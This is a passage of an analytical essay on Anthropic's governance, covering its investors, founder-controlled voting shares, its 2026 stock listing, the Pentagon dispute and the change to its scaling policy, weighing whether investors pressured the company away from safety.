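In September 2025, ICONIQ's estimated Series F purchase of $1.8 billion to $3.5 billion came to between 1% and 1.9% of the company, fully diluted, so ICONIQ may not have held the required stake. Smaller investors would have had to combine their shares with others' to reach it. If the named buyers had split the round evenly, seven of them together would have held enough.

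After the listing, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares at $83 each, while 2% of the issued stock was worth about $22 billion. Every institution that kept even a small part of its Series F stake could now sue, as could a wealthy individual. Holders of Class N stock can sue too, because the right to sue does not depend on votes.

Such a case would be much harder to win than to bring. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no personal interest in the outcome, and if at least some people of sound judgement would approve the decision. A decision to delay or release a model would rarely fail that test. Investors could also use the duty to argue either that the directors had neglected safety or that they had sacrificed too much profit to it.

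### The case for founder control and the case against

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted the Class F share partly to help insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure, and that its leaders had never had extra votes before. Without such a share, a group of funds could buy stock after the listing, replace three directors and campaign for a sale of the company. The Trust's four directors could resist, but they would face a hostile minority on the board and defeats in shareholder votes. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can reject both the funds' candidates and the sale. Popular AI similarly argues that the structure could shelter long-term research from demands for quicker profits.

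Lichtenberg reports that each founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This would reduce their combined stake from about 12.7% of the issued stock to about 2.5%, while the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the general vote. With less to gain from a higher share price, the founders may find it easier to accept a costly precaution. But they would also lose less from a bad decision, and the owners of the other 97.5% could not outvote them.

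The objection is that shareholders can no longer remove the founders' three directors if the founders themselves abandon the mission or manage the company badly. Fried's argument for the kill switch, that people tend to be more careful when they know others can remove them, applies here too. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can also name confidential, ranked successors. Control could therefore pass to people whom investors did not know about when they bought their shares.

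Past returns give investors little reason to refuse such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on US technology listings since 1980. Companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control improves performance, since the most promising companies are best able to insist on it. The figures also do not measure harm to people outside the company.

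How much the weaker shareholder check harms the mission depends on how investors would have used their votes. Their public statements mostly treat safety as something that helps sell Claude, so they might have restrained poor management but not a profitable, dangerous release. The Trust is the more important check on the founders for that kind of release, because its directors can form a board majority and dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz's reading, that founders and employees can override the Trust, therefore matters more to the mission than the investors' lost votes. If that reading is right, the founders could remove the Trust's check on them with enough support from their staff.

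## Pressure on Anthropic before its stock market listing

Investors with few votes can still influence a company if its managers expect to need something from them later. Pressure, in this sense, is influence that works without a vote. An investor may ask for a change, or managers may guess what investors want and act before anyone asks. The argument that the Series F put Anthropic under pressure has three premises and a conclusion:

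1. The investors must eventually sell their shares, so they want a listing.
2. They paid a high price, so they need fast growth to justify it.
3. Anthropic needed their money again in later rounds.
4. Anthropic therefore had reason to please them, by listing sooner or by giving up precautions that slowed its sales.

### The need for growth and for more money

To triple a Series F investor's money in five years, Anthropic would have needed to reach a valuation of $549 billion, ignoring new shares. If buyers by then paid ten times annual revenue for the company, that would have required revenue of about $55 billion, eleven times its August 2025 rate. Its run-rate revenue passed $47 billion within nine months, so these investors soon had little reason for dissatisfaction. But each new round raised the valuation that future growth had to justify. After Series H, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*,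 a note for the data firm PitchBook, what the prospectus would have to show to justify $965 billion.

In *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Reuters put business customers at about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and judged that future share sales, including a listing, depended on that revenue continuing to rise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described how the hope of future money can give investors influence. On 20 July 2025, six weeks before the Series F, he told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that staying at the frontier without it would be "substantially harder". He accepted that the deals would "enrich dictators",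 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. The American Bazaar reported that it now wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" to keep control of its decisions. According to WIRED, Amodei saw that even this could bring influence, because an implicit promise to invest in future rounds would give the investors some "soft power". He wanted to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to other demands, and to hold firm if investors made them. In September, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as one of the round's investors.

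The memo is the best evidence for the argument that investors can put pressure on Anthropic, because its chief executive, Amodei, described how this happens before the round closed. He was writing about Gulf states, but the same reasoning applies to any investor rich enough to matter in the next round. Anthropic's need for capital had already changed its position on whose money it would take.

The Series F investors' influence depended on how easily Anthropic could replace them. Seventeen of the twenty-two named investors invested again in Series G and at least fourteen did in Series H, so Anthropic kept relying on them. But the share price quadrupled between Series F and Series H, so an investor that stayed away in protest would have missed that gain, and another fund would probably have taken its place.

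### Whether the investors had to sell

Private-equity and venture funds have a deadline for selling their holdings, but a ten-year fund raised in 2024 could hold Anthropic until about 2034, so that deadline does not explain a listing fourteen months after the Series F. Mutual funds and investment trusts have no such deadline. A listing frees up a mutual fund's allowance for hard-to-sell assets, even if the fund keeps all its shares.

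Selling Anthropic shares privately was difficult, so a listing was the only dependable way for a holder with billions of dollars of stock to sell. Caproasia reported that Anthropic warned investors in May 2026 that sales of its shares without board approval were void. But one of the six investors interviewed for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) had recently sold on the secondary market.

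Research on mutual funds gives a reason to doubt that they hurried Anthropic toward a listing. *Mutual Fund Investments in Private Firms* (Kwon, Lowry and Qian, 2020), which covers two decades of rapid growth in these investments, concludes that the money lets companies stay private longer. Companies that once had to list to raise large sums can now raise them privately from the same fund managers. Anthropic raised $108 billion in the three rounds from Series F to Series H. Without that money, it would have had to list earlier, borrow more or build less computing capacity.

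Such investors may also make a listing cheaper. *Public Market Players in the Private World* (Huang, Mao, Wang and Zhou, 2021) found less underpricing at companies that had public-market institutions among their private backers. Underpricing is the gap between the offer price and the price at the end of the first day, which is money the company could have raised but didn't. Anthropic's underpricing was still large. Its shares closed their first day $14.17 above the offer price, giving buyers of the 1.127 billion offered shares a paper gain of about $16 billion.

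### The listing and who sold

On 1 June 2026, four days after announcing Series H, Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, saying this gave it "the option to go public". It filed the public version on 26 October. An amendment of 10 November proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). On 18 November, strong demand let Anthropic raise the offering to 980 million shares and the price to $83, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

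Of those 980 million shares, 956.35 million were new and 23.65 million came from existing holders, whom Anthropic identified only as "certain selling stockholders" when it announced the closing. The banks then exercised an option to buy another 147 million new shares, which reduced the existing holders' portion of the offering to 2.1%. Even if Series F investors had supplied all 23.65 million, they would have sold less than 3% of the shares they bought at full price.

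The offering therefore raised money for Anthropic but very little for its backers. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported that the company was working on a plan to let them sell, along with longer than usual lock-ups, which are agreements that bar existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing. Investors could still sell later, as Anthropic's lock-ups expired in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes the schedule from the final prospectus.

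| Release date | Maximum number of shares | Holders or classes |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | 315 million | Directors and officers who are not founders; current and former employees and consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | Class A and Class N |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | Class A and Class N |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | Class A and Class N |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | Class A and Class N |
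| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | Not broken down |
| In stages after later results | The rest | Not broken down |

The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that options and convertible notes could create. Holders can sell only about a tenth of them by 2 February, so the Series F investors' conduct since the listing gives little sign of whether they want to sell. The Information ran a newsletter in November on why venture investors were not "letting go", but lock-ups limited how much they could have sold.

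The same caution applies to GIC. *'IPO and beyond': GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* (Chong, 2026) quotes Chris Emanuel, GIC's head of technology investments, as saying it invests "through the IPO and beyond". The promise is believable because GIC has no outside savers to repay, but GIC gave up nothing by making it the day after trading began.

### How far computing costs explain the listing

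Anthropic's contractual commitments gave it a major reason of its own to raise money. Zinner reports that they totalled roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale to strategic investors. That included $12.5 billion in share purchases by Google and the chip maker AMD that counted towards financing they had already promised.

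Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as showing $131 billion in cash and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That would have covered the next year's commitments without a listing. Existing cash and the new proceeds together come to about $248 billion, which would cover a little over a quarter of the longer-term commitments. The rest must come from revenue or further financing.

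Computing costs can explain why Anthropic wanted a very large sum, but only partly why it sought the money on the stock market in November 2026. It had raised $65 billion privately in May and might have done so again. Further private rounds would have meant asking many of the same funds for ever larger amounts, while a listing opened the company to nearly every investor and gave staff a way to sell their shares. Investors also contributed indirectly to the need for money, because their funding in earlier rounds helped persuade suppliers to commit so much capacity to Anthropic. An investor's demand for a listing may also have played a part, but the other reasons are enough to explain the decision.

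### The dispute with the Pentagon

Investors' attempts to influence Anthropic are most visible in a dispute over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that on 26 February 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede".

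The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said every military contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that the law covered only defence contracts. The Pentagon contract was worth only about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, but the wider ban could have driven away many of the business customers Anthropic's growth depended on.

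ICONIQ and Lightspeed, two of the three firms that led the Series F, contacted Anthropic's executives, according to two of Reuters' sources. One source said the firms were also discussing solutions with other investors. Some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told Anthropic they still supported it but wanted a settlement that would avoid the ban. Some were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

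Reuters does not report that any investor asked Anthropic to drop either exception. Some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) found that several others stayed publicly silent, though one said Anthropic had asked for that silence. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up in a meeting with Hegseth.

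Smaller shareholders were divided. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap told Mathews he disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic, and that the company had done the right thing even if it didn't. Neither firm is among the named Series F investors, and Mathews counted roughly 270 shareholders besides the largest, so these interviews are weak evidence of what the big funds wanted.

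Anthropic kept both exceptions. When the Pentagon formalised the designation in early March, Anthropic vowed to challenge it in court, The Information reported. Amodei also apologised for a leaked memo that called OpenAI's staff "gullible", according to Fortune (2026). Investors had wanted diplomacy like the apology and the continuing talks, but that does not show they caused either. Amodei had refused the Pentagon's terms before the reported contacts, the talks were already under way, and the leak was reason enough to apologise.

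The episode is evidence against the strong claim that large investors could make Anthropic abandon a safety commitment that threatened its sales. The evidence is limited because keeping the commitment also attracted customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. Investors would have had more reason to object to a precaution that lost sales without winning public admiration.

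### The change to the scaling policy

Anthropic loosened a safety commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised its Series G and turned down the Pentagon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, links the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally if those safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

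The policy change suited investors who wanted fast growth and came as Anthropic was raising $30 billion, but the timing is not evidence that investors caused it. Reuters and Mathews both reported on investors' attitudes to Anthropic's safety positions in early March, and neither mentions an investor asking for the new policy. Anthropic attributed the change to competition. A company with no outside shareholders could have made the same change if it feared that its rivals would move ahead.

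Anthropic's leaders may have anticipated what investors would accept, which would be hard to detect because nobody would need to make a request. Board papers or messages could provide evidence if they linked the policy to fundraising, as Amodei linked Gulf money to staying at the frontier in his 2025 memo. Without such evidence, the investors' part in the change is conjecture.

### Investors with other business at Anthropic

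Goldman Sachs had two reasons to favour a listing. Its growth-equity arm bought shares in the Series F and gained from a higher share price. Its investment bank was one of the offering's two lead managers and earned fees only if the listing went ahead. Morgan Stanley was the other lead manager, although its only reason to favour a listing was the fee.

The Series F investment by Goldman's fund may have been worth much more than the fees from the listing. Anthropic expected to keep $117 billion of the gross proceeds, which left at most about $1.1 billion, allowing for rounding, to cover 22 banks' fees and other expenses. An even share of the Series F would have cost the fund about $590 million and been worth $3.5 billion at the listing price. However, most of that gain would belong to the fund's clients, and the actual size of the investment is not public.

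Private-equity firms can bring Anthropic customers as well as money. Blackstone, for instance, controls many companies that could buy Claude, and it could recommend Claude or a rival to them. GIC offers something similar through its network, which Emanuel said it uses to support Anthropic's expansion. Such investors keep some influence after a listing, even though Anthropic can then raise money elsewhere. They also depend on Anthropic if their companies come to rely on Claude.

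### Safety as a selling point

The Series F investors who mentioned safety in public mostly treated it as a selling point, and one early investor told Mathews that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. This counts against the pressure argument, which depends on investors seeing safety mainly as a cost. Investors who see safety as a selling point have reason to defend the commitments that attract customers, but not those that customers would rather do without.

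Mowshowitz criticised how Anthropic presented safety to prospective investors in the listing. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would take other steps to slow AI development only if the whole industry did.

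A prospectus has to attract buyers as well as warn them, so Anthropic had a motive for this tone regardless of who bought its shares in 2025. The filing's cover does state the directors' balancing duty. But if Mowshowitz is right, buyers may have underestimated how much profit Anthropic would give up for safety, and they could put new pressure on the company the first time it makes an expensive choice.
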